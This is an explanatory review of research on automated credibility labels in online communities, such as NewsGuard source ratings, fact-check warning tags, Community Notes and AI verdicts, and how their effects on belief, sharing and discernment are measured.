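# How automated credibility labels affect reasoning in online communities

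## What credibility labels are and how their effects are measured

A credibility label is any sign attached to a post, link or answer that indicates how far to trust it. It may be an icon beside a search result, a notice on a photograph, an automated comment under a news link, or a sentence from a chatbot. *The emerging science of content labeling* (Morrow, Swire-Thompson and colleagues, 2022) defines content labels more broadly, as attachments that give the viewer context, which include warnings about violent images. Websites and moderators often prefer credibility labels to deletion because the post stays up and readers still decide for themselves.

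### Four kinds of label

A source rating is an assessment of a publisher, made without checking each article that the publisher's rating appears beside. Journalists at the company NewsGuard mark news sites pass or fail on nine weighted criteria, and the points add up to a score from 0 to 100. According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, people who install its browser extension see the score as an icon next to links on search engines and social media.

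A warning tag marks a particular post or headline as false, disputed or misleading. Outside the United States, independent fact-checkers rate posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta adds a notice to those they rate false (Meta, *How fact-checking works*, 2025). In the United States, Meta has moved to Community Notes, a system first used on X, in which a short sourced comment appears under a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta began testing the notes in sixteen Latin American countries in September 2026. It is keeping its fact-checkers during the test (Loupia, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, 2026), though it has hinted that the arrangement could end.

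A bot annotation is a comment that software posts under someone's contribution to rate, correct or question it. For example, when a member of a news forum shares a link, an automated account might reply within seconds with a rating of the publisher's political bias. Unlike an icon, the reply is part of the conversation, so people can argue with it or vote it down.

A chatbot verdict is a statement by an AI system that a claim is true, false or uncertain. On X, for instance, a user can ask Grok in a reply whether a post is true, and Grok answers in the same thread. Grok runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

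Rating publishers takes little effort, but it can miss misleading stories from credible outlets. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) describes a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically true, but it implied that the vaccine caused the death, which nobody had evidence for at the time. Because the *Tribune* is a credible outlet, a source rating would not have flagged the story, which became the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021.

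Verdicts on individual claims come late or never. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of posts on X, uses publisher ratings instead, because no verdict on a tweet's claim exists when the site first recommends it. Even so, matching links against lists of high- and low-credibility publishers produced ratings for only about 2.2% of the records.

Software nearly always applies automated credibility labels, but the judgment behind them may come from paid staff (NewsGuard), a crowd (Community Notes) or a model (Grok). At Meta, a human rates one post, then software finds identical or nearly identical posts and copies the notice to them. Meta generally does not extend the notice to posts that make a similar claim in other words, because a small change of phrasing can turn a false claim into a true one. Forum members who complain about "the bot" may therefore be objecting to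 ratings made by people.

Readers respond somewhat differently to a label depending on who made the judgment. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) reports an experiment that tested warnings from a platform, a crowd, fact-checkers and AI against no warning. All four changed trust in false information, but not all of them changed people's intentions to share it. The AI warnings were slightly more effective overall, and only the AI warnings worked regardless of how much participants already trusted news organisations. These results cover only false information, but labels can also change how people judge true information.

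### Discernment and general scepticism

Suppose readers believe 60% of the true posts they see and 40% of the false ones. Discernment is the difference between how much people believe (or share) true items and how much they believe (or share) false ones, so here it is 20 percentage points. Now compare two labels:

| | Belief in true posts | Belief in false posts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
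| Label A | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
| Label B | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

Both labels cut belief in false posts by 15 points, so an experiment that showed people only false posts would find them equally effective. But Label A improved discernment, the ability to tell true from false, while Label B produced general scepticism, a fall in belief in true and false posts alike that leaves discernment unchanged. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that researchers should show people a mix of true and false items, test discernment first, and then look at each type separately to see where belief changed.

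The made-up baseline is close to the ratings found in real studies. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the accuracy of true news at 0.60 on average and false news at 0.36. They erred slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news.

Discernment gives true and false items equal weight, though most of what people see online is true. Suppose 90 out of 100 posts are true. Without a label, readers wrongly reject 36 true posts and wrongly accept 4 false ones, which makes 40 mistakes. Label B raises the total to 52. Label A also raises it, to 43, because a small loss of belief across many true posts outweighs a large improvement on a few false ones. With these numbers, Label A reduces the total only if fewer than three-quarters of the posts are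 true. Label A may still be worth using when it raises the total, since believing in a fake cancer cure is worse than doubting a true football result, but somebody has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Guay and colleagues want researchers to state such weights before running the experiment.

Psychologists often analyze the same problem with signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how people tell a real pattern from noise. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng's *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* separates "truth sensitivity" (another name for discernment) from the threshold a person sets for accepting any claim. Label B raises the threshold without improving sensitivity. The paper adds a third factor, myside bias, which is people's tendency to set a lower threshold for claims that fit their existing beliefs. Its cautionary example is a family of games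 that train players to spot manipulation. The games reduced acceptance of misinformation, but a reanalysis traced the drop to higher thresholds.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, who saw them on a mock Facebook page. In the United States, most of these interventions lowered belief in false claims, and most also lowered belief in true ones. Only the American fact-checks improved discernment, and one type of news coverage made it worse in Poland. All the effects in the American sample had disappeared a week later.

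Van der Linden and colleagues are less worried about the added scepticism, which they suggest may partly be an artefact of study design, for example when a study contains more false items than true ones. An excess of false items can't explain the result from Hoes and colleagues, who asked about three true claims and two false ones. More encouragingly, the megastudy *Combating misinformation* tested nine interventions on 33,233 Americans and found that a wide variety of them can improve discernment. General scepticism looks like a real risk that depends on the label, so there is good reason to measure it every time a label is tested.

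### Calibration

Calibration measures how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right, which discernment does not capture. A reader who is 80% sure of each of ten claims but right about only six is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, scores a single judgment. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the reader was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower scores are better. Our reader scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on each claim she got right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on each claim she got wrong. Her average over all ten is 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering "50%" every time.

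Good calibration does not guarantee discernment. If half the claims in a set are true, someone who rates every claim 50% likely to be true is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished the true claims from the false ones. A label could plausibly improve one measure and worsen the other, for example by making readers more accurate but far too certain.

### Why studies of the same label can disagree

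In a survey experiment, researchers randomly show some participants posts with a label and others the same posts without it, then ask what they believe or would share. Randomisation makes it fairly clear what caused any difference. The trouble is the setting. People scrolling through a feed may never glance at a label, while survey participants have little else to look at. Pfänder and Altay warn that merely asking people to rate accuracy may improve their discernment, because it makes them think about accuracy. (Even captive participants miss a lot: more than a third of those in the study by Hoes and colleagues failed a check on whether they had registered what they were shown.)

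The choice of headlines also matters. Most experiments take their false headlines from fact-checking sites. Pfänder and Altay found that people were worse at telling true from false, and tended to believe too much, in three papers that used fresh headlines pulled automatically from news outlets. The samples are also geographically narrow. Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023) reviewed misinformation research and found that 78% of studies drew on participants from the United States or Europe.

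Surveys often measure sharing by asking participants whether they would share a post, but Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy (2025), in *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions*, caution that the answers may not reflect real behaviour. Belief is also a poor proxy for sharing. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which Americans judged the truth of political information quite accurately, yet were about as willing to share the false items as the true ones.

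A field experiment randomly assigns who gets the label in a real setting, such as a live forum or people's own browsers, and records what they do. This avoids an artificial setting, but many people who get the label will ignore it or switch it off. Researchers therefore usually report an intent-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned the label with everyone not assigned it, whether or not they noticed it. For example, if a label adds 10 points of discernment among the quarter of people who read it and has no effect on the rest, the intent-to-treat effect is 2.5 points.

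Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results to Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. In Hoes and colleagues' American sample, the strongest fact-check lowered belief in false claims by 0.37 points on a four-point scale. The standard deviation was 0.86, so d was roughly 0.4, which is generally considered small to medium.

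Observational studies use records that platforms already hold. They cover real behaviour on a large scale, but the labels are not assigned at random. Labelled posts may be more popular or more blatantly false than the rest, or the label may arrive when interest is already fading. A later drop in sharing could therefore come from the label or from the usual decline in interest as a post ages.

Raw counts are even weaker evidence. Meta announced in September 2026 that its American programme had produced more than 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people had seen one in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that such numbers are of little use for judging effectiveness. This objection seems right, because the counts include no comparison with people who saw the same posts without a note. They also leave out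 the posts that never got one. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

A survey can find that credibility labels have a sizable benefit, while a field experiment finds a tiny one and platform data show something different, even if none of them contains a mistake.

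### Better judgment, no effect or backlash

A label can improve readers' judgment, meaning their discernment or calibration. It can have no effect on discernment, either because readers ignore it or because it lowers belief in true and false items equally. Separate figures for true and false items are needed to tell these two cases apart. Or it can provoke backlash, meaning any hostile reaction to the label.

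Backlash comes in three forms. The first is backfire, in which a correction strengthens belief in the claim it corrects. Van der Linden and colleagues consider it fairly rare. The second is worse behaviour after a correction, such as sharing less reliable sources or posting more abuse. In the third, users reject whoever issued the label, for example by blocking the bot or deciding that the fact-checkers are partisan. A belief survey can miss this third form entirely. Zubairu and colleagues point out that common measures of trust don't distinguish distrust of the post from distrust of the warning on it.

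Labels can also do harm without making anyone angry. In the implied truth effect, for example, warning tags on some items raise belief in the items without tags.

### Measuring a discussion

Most of these measures describe individuals, but a forum also changes with who stays and who posts. If 40 of a forum's 100 members believe a false claim and a bot annoys 20 of them into leaving, the share who believe it falls from 40% to 25%, the same drop as under Labels A and B, although nobody has changed their mind. Conversely, members may privately accept a correction but say nothing, which leaves the thread unchanged.

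To show that a group's discussion improved, researchers have to check whether the claims in the comments are more accurate, whether people offer evidence and respond to it, and whether false comments get fewer votes and less attention. The people who score the comments should not know which threads had the label. Researchers have to exclude the bot's own comments, or a thread could look better sourced only because the bot posted a link. They also need to track who stops posting and how much of the thread turns into an argument about the bot.

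It is safer to randomise whole threads than individual members, because members who see a label may repeat its content to those who don't, which spoils the comparison group. Where members carry what they learn from one thread to the next, it is safer to randomise whole communities. Both approaches need many more comments for the same statistical confidence, because comments in one thread resemble each other, and a thousand replies under a single post are closer to one independent observation than to a thousand.

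## Source ratings in the browser: the NewsGuard field experiment

NewsGuard's browser extension is one of the few source ratings that researchers have tested while people browsed as usual. In the summer of 2020, a team based mainly at New York University offered a random group of Americans an incentive to install it, then tracked which news sites some of them visited. On average, the ratings had almost no effect, which is puzzling because survey experiments with similar ratings find clear benefits.

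### How NewsGuard scores a site

NewsGuard concedes that marking each criterion pass or fail makes some scores less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. These are the weights in the version of April 2026:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish much false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
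| Corrects errors openly | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

Sites that score below 60 count as unreliable. Accuracy carries the most weight, but a site can fall below the line without publishing anything false. If it never issues corrections, mixes opinion into its news and fails the last four criteria, it scores 50. Conversely, a site that loses the top 40 points for false and irresponsible reporting would still reach 60 if it passed everything else. (That is unlikely in practice, since a site that leaves its falsehoods uncorrected loses another 12.5.)

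A trained journalist assesses each site and explains its score in what NewsGuard calls a Nutrition Label. If the site seems likely to fail a criterion, the journalist asks its owner for comment. At least one senior editor and both of the company's chief executives then review the label. Satire sites and platforms that host users' posts get a description but no score.

During the 2020 trial, the extension showed the result as a coloured shield beside links in search results and social media feeds, and in the browser bar when someone opened a site. Green meant a score of 60 or above, red meant a score below 60, grey marked user-generated content, and gold marked satire. CNN and Fox News had green shields, while Gateway Pundit and Daily Kos had red ones. Clicking a shield opened the explanation. The company has since replaced red and green with the score itself, so the trial tested a cruder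 label than the one people see today. According to NewsGuard's *Note to Users*, the two colours hid large differences, such as that between a site with 65 points and one with 95.

### The trial

For *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues recruited American adults through the survey company YouGov. To make the groups similarly cooperative, they asked everyone whether they were willing to install a browser extension before choosing at random who would get the incentive to install NewsGuard. In late May and early June, 3,862 people answered the first survey, and 3,337 of them also completed the second in late June. For 968 people who had agreed to share their browsing history with YouGov, the researchers could also see which news sites they visited on their computers.

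On 1 July, NewsGuard started charging $2.99 a month for the extension. People who did not pay still saw shields, but the colours no longer reflected the ratings. The researchers had planned for this and used it to check whether any change in habits would outlast the labels.

An automated script checked whether the extension was installed and active. In the group offered the incentive, 95% passed the first check, and 80% passed both that check and another in the last week of June. About 1% of the control group already had the extension. These rates are high for a field experiment, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's report that 57% of the treatment group who completed the second survey had installed it. The main results are intent-to-treat effects, so they include people who never installed the extension. If 57% is right, the effect on people who actually had it would be about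 1.75 times as large as the effects below, which would still be small.

The researchers measured the quality of people's news diets in five ways: the average NewsGuard score of the sites they visited, and the number and share of their visits to reliable and to unreliable sites. None changed significantly, either while the ratings were on or in the two weeks after 1 July. Every estimated effect was below 0.08 standard deviations.

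The second survey asked people to judge ten widely circulated statements, half about the Black Lives Matter movement and half about COVID-19. Six were false, including the claims that protesters were paid to attend and that 5G spreads the virus (Nieman Lab, *Do browser extensions keep anyone away from fake news sites?*, 2022). The extension did not measurably change belief in the false statements or the true ones, with effects below 0.03 standard deviations, so it neither improved discernment nor caused general scepticism. It also had no measurable effect on trust in the media, political cynicism or hostility towards the other party.

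Aslett and colleagues write that they can rule out even very small effects, with a Cohen's d of about 0.07 for the survey answers and 0.09 for browsing. These are close to the smallest effects the trial had an 80% chance of detecting, which is a slightly weaker standard than ruling them out. Their formal test for a negligible effect used a looser limit of 0.2, and every outcome fell within it. By either standard, a large average benefit is very unlikely.

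Users were not hostile to the ratings. Among those who installed the extension, 94% felt neutral or positive about it, and 41% liked it.

### Why the average hardly moved

Most participants had little to gain from red shields on unreliable news sites because they rarely or never visited those sites. In the two to three weeks before the trial, more than 65% of those with browsing data visited no unreliable news sites. The average score of the sites people visited was 87.6 out of 100, and only 1.5% of participants had an average below 60.

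If the shields had improved news diets by 0.2 standard deviations among the 35% who visited unreliable sites and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would have been 0.07 standard deviations. The trial could not reliably detect an effect that small in the browsing data.

Even people who visited such sites may rarely have seen a rating before they clicked. The median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. A 2024 study, *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, attributes visits to unreliable sites from search engines largely to searches for a particular site. Someone who types "Gateway Pundit" into Google has already decided where to go before seeing the red shield next to the link.

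This explains the browsing result better than the survey result, since people can believe a false claim about COVID-19 without visiting an unreliable news site. The extension could affect such beliefs only indirectly, because it rated publishers and did not address the claims about paid protesters or 5G. A participant who had heard the 5G story from a relative, or read it on her phone, would have seen nothing from the extension to contradict it.

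Alternatively, people may have seen the shields and disregarded them. Aslett and colleagues suggest that when opinions about news outlets follow party lines, a small icon may be too weak to shift them. The researchers couldn't distinguish this from lack of exposure because they recorded what people opened, not what appeared on their screens.

### The people with the worst news diets

After finding no average effect, the researchers divided participants by the quality of their news diets before the trial. In the lowest tenth, the extension raised the average score of the sites people visited by 5.4% while the ratings were on, and by 8.6% after 1 July. For someone whose news diet averaged 70 points, the gains would be about 4 points and then 6. These gains are measured against similar people in the control group, so they aren't just the worst diets moving back towards the average.

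NewsGuard (2022) presented the trial as proof that its ratings help the people most exposed to misinformation, though further down the announcement it acknowledged that there was no average effect. Guess told Nieman Lab that a lasting change in behaviour from such a subtle intervention was "quite remarkable", but the change may not be real.

This result warrants caution. The researchers had not preregistered the analysis, meaning they had not publicly committed to it before seeing the data. Ten possible cut-off points, five measures of news diet and two periods give up to a hundred results, and about five in a hundred would pass the usual test of significance by luck even if the labels had no effect. The groups overlap, so the number of chance findings could be higher or lower. The lowest tenth also contains only about 97 people, split between treatment and control.

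The researchers had preregistered a closely related test of whether the extension worked better for people who got a larger share of their news from unreliable sites, and they found no consistent evidence that it did. They argue that this kind of test is poorly suited to the data because so few people read much unreliable news. That's a fair point, but the encouraging result then depends on which analysis one prefers.

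The increase after 1 July is odd too. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people gradually learned which sites to trust, which is plausible, but with so few people the difference between 5.4% and 8.6% could easily be noise. A higher average score also doesn't show that people gave up unreliable sites, since they could have raised it by adding reliable ones to their reading. Aslett and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems about right. It is a good reason to run a trial with many more heavy readers of unreliable news.

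### Ratings beside headlines in survey experiments

*Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (Celadin, Capraro and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,627 Americans saw 24 real headlines, half true and half false, and said how likely they would be to share each one. A control group saw no ratings. The others saw a one-to-five-star rating of the publisher on half of the headlines. Some learned that the ratings came from eight professional fact-checkers, others that they came from 970 laypeople.

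The table gives the change from the control group, on a scale where 0 is "extremely unlikely" to share and 1 is "extremely likely".

| | Fact-checkers' stars | Laypeople's stars |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing of false headlines with stars | −0.084 | −0.042 |
| Sharing of true headlines with stars | +0.006 | +0.011 |
| Discernment, headlines with stars | +0.090 | +0.052 |
| Discernment, headlines without stars | +0.045 | +0.033 |

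The changes for true headlines are indistinguishable from zero, so this is better discernment and not general scepticism. It is a modest gain: participants answered on a six-point scale, and the fact-checkers' stars moved false headlines by less than half a step. Discernment also improved for the headlines without stars, the reverse of what the implied truth effect would predict. Celadin and colleagues think the stars got people thinking about reliability in general. (They had meant to preregister this part of the analysis and forgot.)

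Ratings of individual accounts have also worked well. In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* (Prike, Butler and Ecker, 2024), 415 Americans used a mock social network with 80 posts, half of them false. Some participants saw a credibility score from 0 to 100 for every account, including their own, which usually fell when they liked or shared a false post. These participants liked and shared fewer false posts. Afterwards, they also believed false claims less and true claims more, which is a better result than most labels achieve.

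The effect of the scores themselves is harder to determine. Accounts that posted true claims averaged 55 points and those that posted false ones averaged 42, so a score was a weak clue to whether a claim was true, while the comments under every post correctly confirmed or refuted its claim. The scores may have worked mainly by giving participants a reputation to protect, and so a reason to read the comments. NewsGuard's shields put only the publisher's reputation at stake, not the reader's.

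*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 21,000 judgments, in which showing counts of likes, shares and comments had no reliable effect on how accurate people thought headlines were.

The mix of headlines partly explains why the stars worked and the shields did not. In Celadin and colleagues' experiment, half the headlines came from unreliable publishers, so a rating that put people off one in four of those items would have had plenty of chances to work. In the field trial, the same rating would have had no effect on the browsing of the 65% of people who never visited an unreliable site.

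The stars were also more informative than they would be in an ordinary news feed, because all the false headlines came from seven sites known for fabricating or grossly distorting news, and all the true ones came from publishers that fact-checkers rate highly. Anyone who judged the headlines by their publisher would have got nearly all of them right.

The studies also differed in how attentive their participants were. Celadin and colleagues explained the stars in advance and excluded the 623 people who failed an attention check. The field trial rightly kept its inattentive participants, because real users are often inattentive.

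Finally, the studies measured different things. Saying you wouldn't share a story is easier than changing what you read for several weeks. In a 2019 survey by Gallup and the Knight Foundation, which NewsGuard cites in its announcement, 63% of the extension's users said they would be less likely to share stories from sites with a red rating. Aslett and colleagues did not measure sharing, so their trial doesn't contradict the survey, but it does give some reason to doubt that such answers predict what people do.

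### Do raters agree with each other?

A source rating is only useful if the judgment behind it is sound. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 websites. The sets included NewsGuard's ratings and those of Media Bias/Fact Check, which a bot later posted in news communities on the forum network Lemmy. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most were high enough for the paper to conclude that experts broadly agree on which sites are better than others, even though they use different criteria.

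The raters agree less about what score should separate reliable sites from unreliable ones. If the pass mark were 60% of the maximum score, 80% of the sites rated by one group of fact-checkers would fail, but only 29% of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media. Much of this gap arises because the raters chose different sites to assess, but they can also disagree sharply about the same site. On a scale from 0 to 1, the news site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

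Because of the pass mark, a small change in a site's score can also change the colour of its shield. Fox News had a green shield during the 2020 trial, but by September 2022 its NewsGuard score was 57, which meant a red one. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) found that the company's ratings had been fairly stable since 2022, but warned researchers against reducing them to "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy".

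Conservative critics accuse NewsGuard of bias. Lühring's team found no evidence of it, according to Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), a summary from the institute where several of them work. They attribute the low scores of right-leaning American sites to the many small partisan outlets that lack basic editorial practices. This explanation takes NewsGuard's criteria as given, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the criteria are slanted. The agreement with other raters is better evidence, since they use different criteria, but they could all share a bias.

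### What a source rating leaves out

Even a perfect source rating can't establish whether a particular article is true. Suppose one in five stories is false on a site with a red rating, compared with one in a hundred on a site with a green rating. The rating is useful because a story from the red-rated site is twenty times as likely to be false, but a reader who dismisses every story from that site will be wrong about four out of five of them. Lin and colleagues note that low-quality sites often reprint articles from reliable agencies such as the Associated Press.

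The opposite mistake may be more serious. Prike and colleagues warn that when a normally reliable source gets something wrong, its high rating could make the error more believable and harder to correct. Source ratings also don't help readers judge posts without links.

### The dispute with US regulators

Advertisers also buy NewsGuard's ratings to decide where to place their ads, so a low score can cost a publisher money. This has made the company a political target. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused it of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media. In May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over documents about its work, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

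The FTC also set a condition on the merger of the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic that in effect stops the combined firm from using NewsGuard. According to the R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, a commentary that sides with NewsGuard, the FTC widened the condition after a complaint from Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low score. NewsGuard sued in February, calling the condition a blacklist and the investigation censorship (NewsGuard, 2026). The FTC denies that its demand for documents was retaliation, and presents its wider campaign as an antitrust matter. In April 2026, the FTC and a coalition of states took action against what they described as collusion between the largest advertising agencies.

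Two days after that announcement, the FTC withdrew its demand for documents. The merger condition stayed in force, along with similar restrictions on the agencies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. In October 2026, appeals court judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

This backlash against the rater came from officials and a publisher with a low score, while the users in the field trial were mostly content. The backlash could limit the use of source ratings more than any finding about whether they work.

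## "False" tags on headlines and their effect on untagged ones

Warning tags judge individual headlines instead of publishers, so they avoid the main weakness of source ratings. In survey experiments, tags usually make people less likely to believe or share the tagged headline. But they can also make people trust false headlines that have no tag. Fact-checkers examine only a small fraction of what people post, so even a small effect on untagged headlines could outweigh a larger effect on tagged ones.

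### Headlines with a tag

In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the research and concluded that tags reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. The size of the benefit depends on the tag's design and the content being tagged. But American conservatives tend to see more misinformation than liberals and to trust fact-checkers less, so tags could work well on average and still fail among the people who most need them.

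In 2021 and 2022, Martel and Rand ran 21 experiments on this question with 14,133 Americans. Participants saw between 12 and 36 headlines, some true and some false. A randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false ones, and a control group saw no warnings. Ten of the experiments asked how accurate the headlines were, and eleven asked whether participants would share them. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) gives these results for the false headlines with warnings:

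| | All participants | Participants with low trust in fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | −27.6% | −12.9% |
| Willingness to share | −24.6% | −16.7% |

These are relative changes, so if 40% of people believed a false headline without a warning, about 29% would believe it with one, or 35% among people with low trust in fact-checkers. Distrust roughly halved the effect on belief, but MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that the warnings still worked for the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least and for those furthest to the political right.

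Martel and Rand suggest two possible reasons why people heed warnings from fact-checkers they distrust. Some may doubt how fact-checkers choose what to check but not their competence, or the warning may make people look at the headline again and notice other signs that it is false. Some Republicans may also have expressed distrust mainly because their party's leaders do. Concern for reputation could also contribute, though nobody else in a survey experiment sees what participants choose to share.

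### Who issues the warning

If distrust of fact-checkers weakens their warnings, warnings from another source might work better. In a May 2023 experiment for *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Benjamin Horne showed 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter eight posts each, half of them false. A control group saw no warnings. The other groups saw a warning on every false post, supposedly from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool.

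The platform's warnings reduced trust the least (a Cohen's d of 0.27) and the AI tool's reduced it the most (0.43). But after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the differences between issuers was significant, so the AI tool's overall lead may be due to chance. The effects on sharing were even smaller, partly because the control group was already unlikely to share the false posts, averaging −3.26 on a scale from −4 (extremely unlikely to share any of them) to 4.

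Who issued the warning mattered more to people who distrusted news organisations. Among them, the AI tool's warnings had an effect of 0.47, compared with 0.21 for fact-checkers and 0.20 for other users, while the platform's warnings had no significant effect. Perhaps these participants saw the AI tool as more neutral than people or companies. The tool was also unrealistically accurate, flagging every false post and no true ones. Yaqub and colleagues (2020), whom Horne cites, found the opposite ranking for sharing, with fact-checkers most effective and AI least. It is too early to conclude that AI warnings work best for people who distrust news organisations.

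About 90% of the participants who had seen warnings remembered seeing some. But when asked which headlines had carried them, they correctly recalled only 60% on average, even though they had just finished the task. People would probably remember fewer in a real feed, where they see more posts and pay less attention.

### Twitter's "disputed" tags

The main evidence against warning tags comes from studies of Twitter's "disputed" notices, which the company used around the 2020 American election. In December 2020, Blanchar and Norris showed 1,078 Americans four real tweets in which Donald Trump falsely alleged election fraud (*Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, 2024). A randomly chosen group saw each tweet with Twitter's tag, "This claim about election fraud is disputed".

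Among the 290 Trump voters, the tag made no significant overall difference to how true they rated the tweets. But those who knew a lot about politics rated the tweets 0.58 points truer on a seven-point scale with the tag than without it, and those who had been sceptical that fraud helped Joe Biden rated them 0.59 points truer. Almost all Biden voters rejected the claims with or without the tag, so it could do little to reduce their belief.

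The evidence for the apparent backfire in these two groups of Trump voters is shaky. The result for knowledgeable voters narrowly misses statistical significance after correction (p = 0.069). Only about 50 of the Trump voters scored that high on the knowledge quiz, and only about 40 were sceptical enough of fraud to be in the second group. Blanchar and Norris had expected political knowledge to weaken the tag's effect, not to reverse it. They are more confident that the tag failed to help than that it did harm.

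Lees, McCarter and Sarno (2022), in *Twitter's Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, tested a similar tag on 318 Americans. Each saw ten true headlines, ten false headlines with the tag and ten false headlines without it. Participants believed the two sets of false headlines about equally. Democrats were less willing to share the tagged ones, but Republicans were not. (The paper's full title says the tags worked on independents too, but the difference between tagged and untagged false headlines was not quite significant for them.)

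A serious flaw in this design is that every participant saw the tag on the same ten false headlines, which Lees and colleagues had chosen at random. If those ten happened to be more believable than the other false headlines, that would have hidden any benefit of the tag. Rotating the tags between headlines would have solved this problem. The researchers also added the comparisons between parties only after most of their planned hypotheses failed.

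Martel and Rand's experiments are much stronger than Blanchar and Norris's in sample size and design. Martel and Rand used well over a hundred headlines and recruited people through several survey platforms, while Blanchar and Norris used four tweets by one politician. But both sets of results can be right, because the studies tested different tags on different claims.

"Disputed" is a weak word because it could mean that the evidence is mixed. Clayton and colleagues (2020), whom Blanchar and Norris cite, found that tagging headlines "rated false" reduced belief in them more than tagging them "disputed" did. Twitter later switched to labels such as "misleading".

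The claims were also unusually hard to correct. Trump's voters had heard him allege election fraud for weeks, while most headlines in these experiments are far less familiar. A voter who expects Twitter to dispute Trump's claims whether or not they are true learns nothing from the tag. If she thinks Twitter is especially keen to suppress damaging truths, the tag gives her a reason to believe the claim. Blanchar and Norris couldn't tell whether participants reasoned this way or just resented the correction.

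Tags probably reduce belief in most false headlines, including among people who distrust fact-checkers. A vaguely worded tag on a politician's famous claim probably does little to persuade that politician's supporters, but there is little evidence that it makes them believe the claim more.

### Headlines without a tag

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how tagging some false headlines affects the ones that fact-checkers miss. In Study 1, they showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The treatment group saw Facebook's then-new tag, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on six of the twelve false headlines.

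On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average accuracy rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating of untagged false headlines rose to 0.229, and that of true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. Both effects are small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the tag. The tag worked about twice as well on false headlines that suited the participant's politics as on those that did not, and there was no backfire effect.

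Study 2 used a much more obvious tag, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants had said they would be willing to share political content on social media. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags, another saw "FALSE" on twelve of the sixteen false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" on twelve of the sixteen true ones. The table shows how many of the headlines people would consider sharing.

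| | No tags | "FALSE" tags only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a tag | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a tag | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines with a tag | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a tag | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When "FALSE" was the only tag used, people became more willing to share untagged false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that, in both studies, this implied truth effect was about a third as large as the effect on tagged headlines.

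The tags still did more good than harm in Study 2. Across all false headlines, tagged and untagged, the share that people would consider sharing fell from 29.8% to 21.1%. Discernment in sharing rose from 11 points to 23. But three-quarters of the false headlines were tagged, a proportion no platform comes close to.

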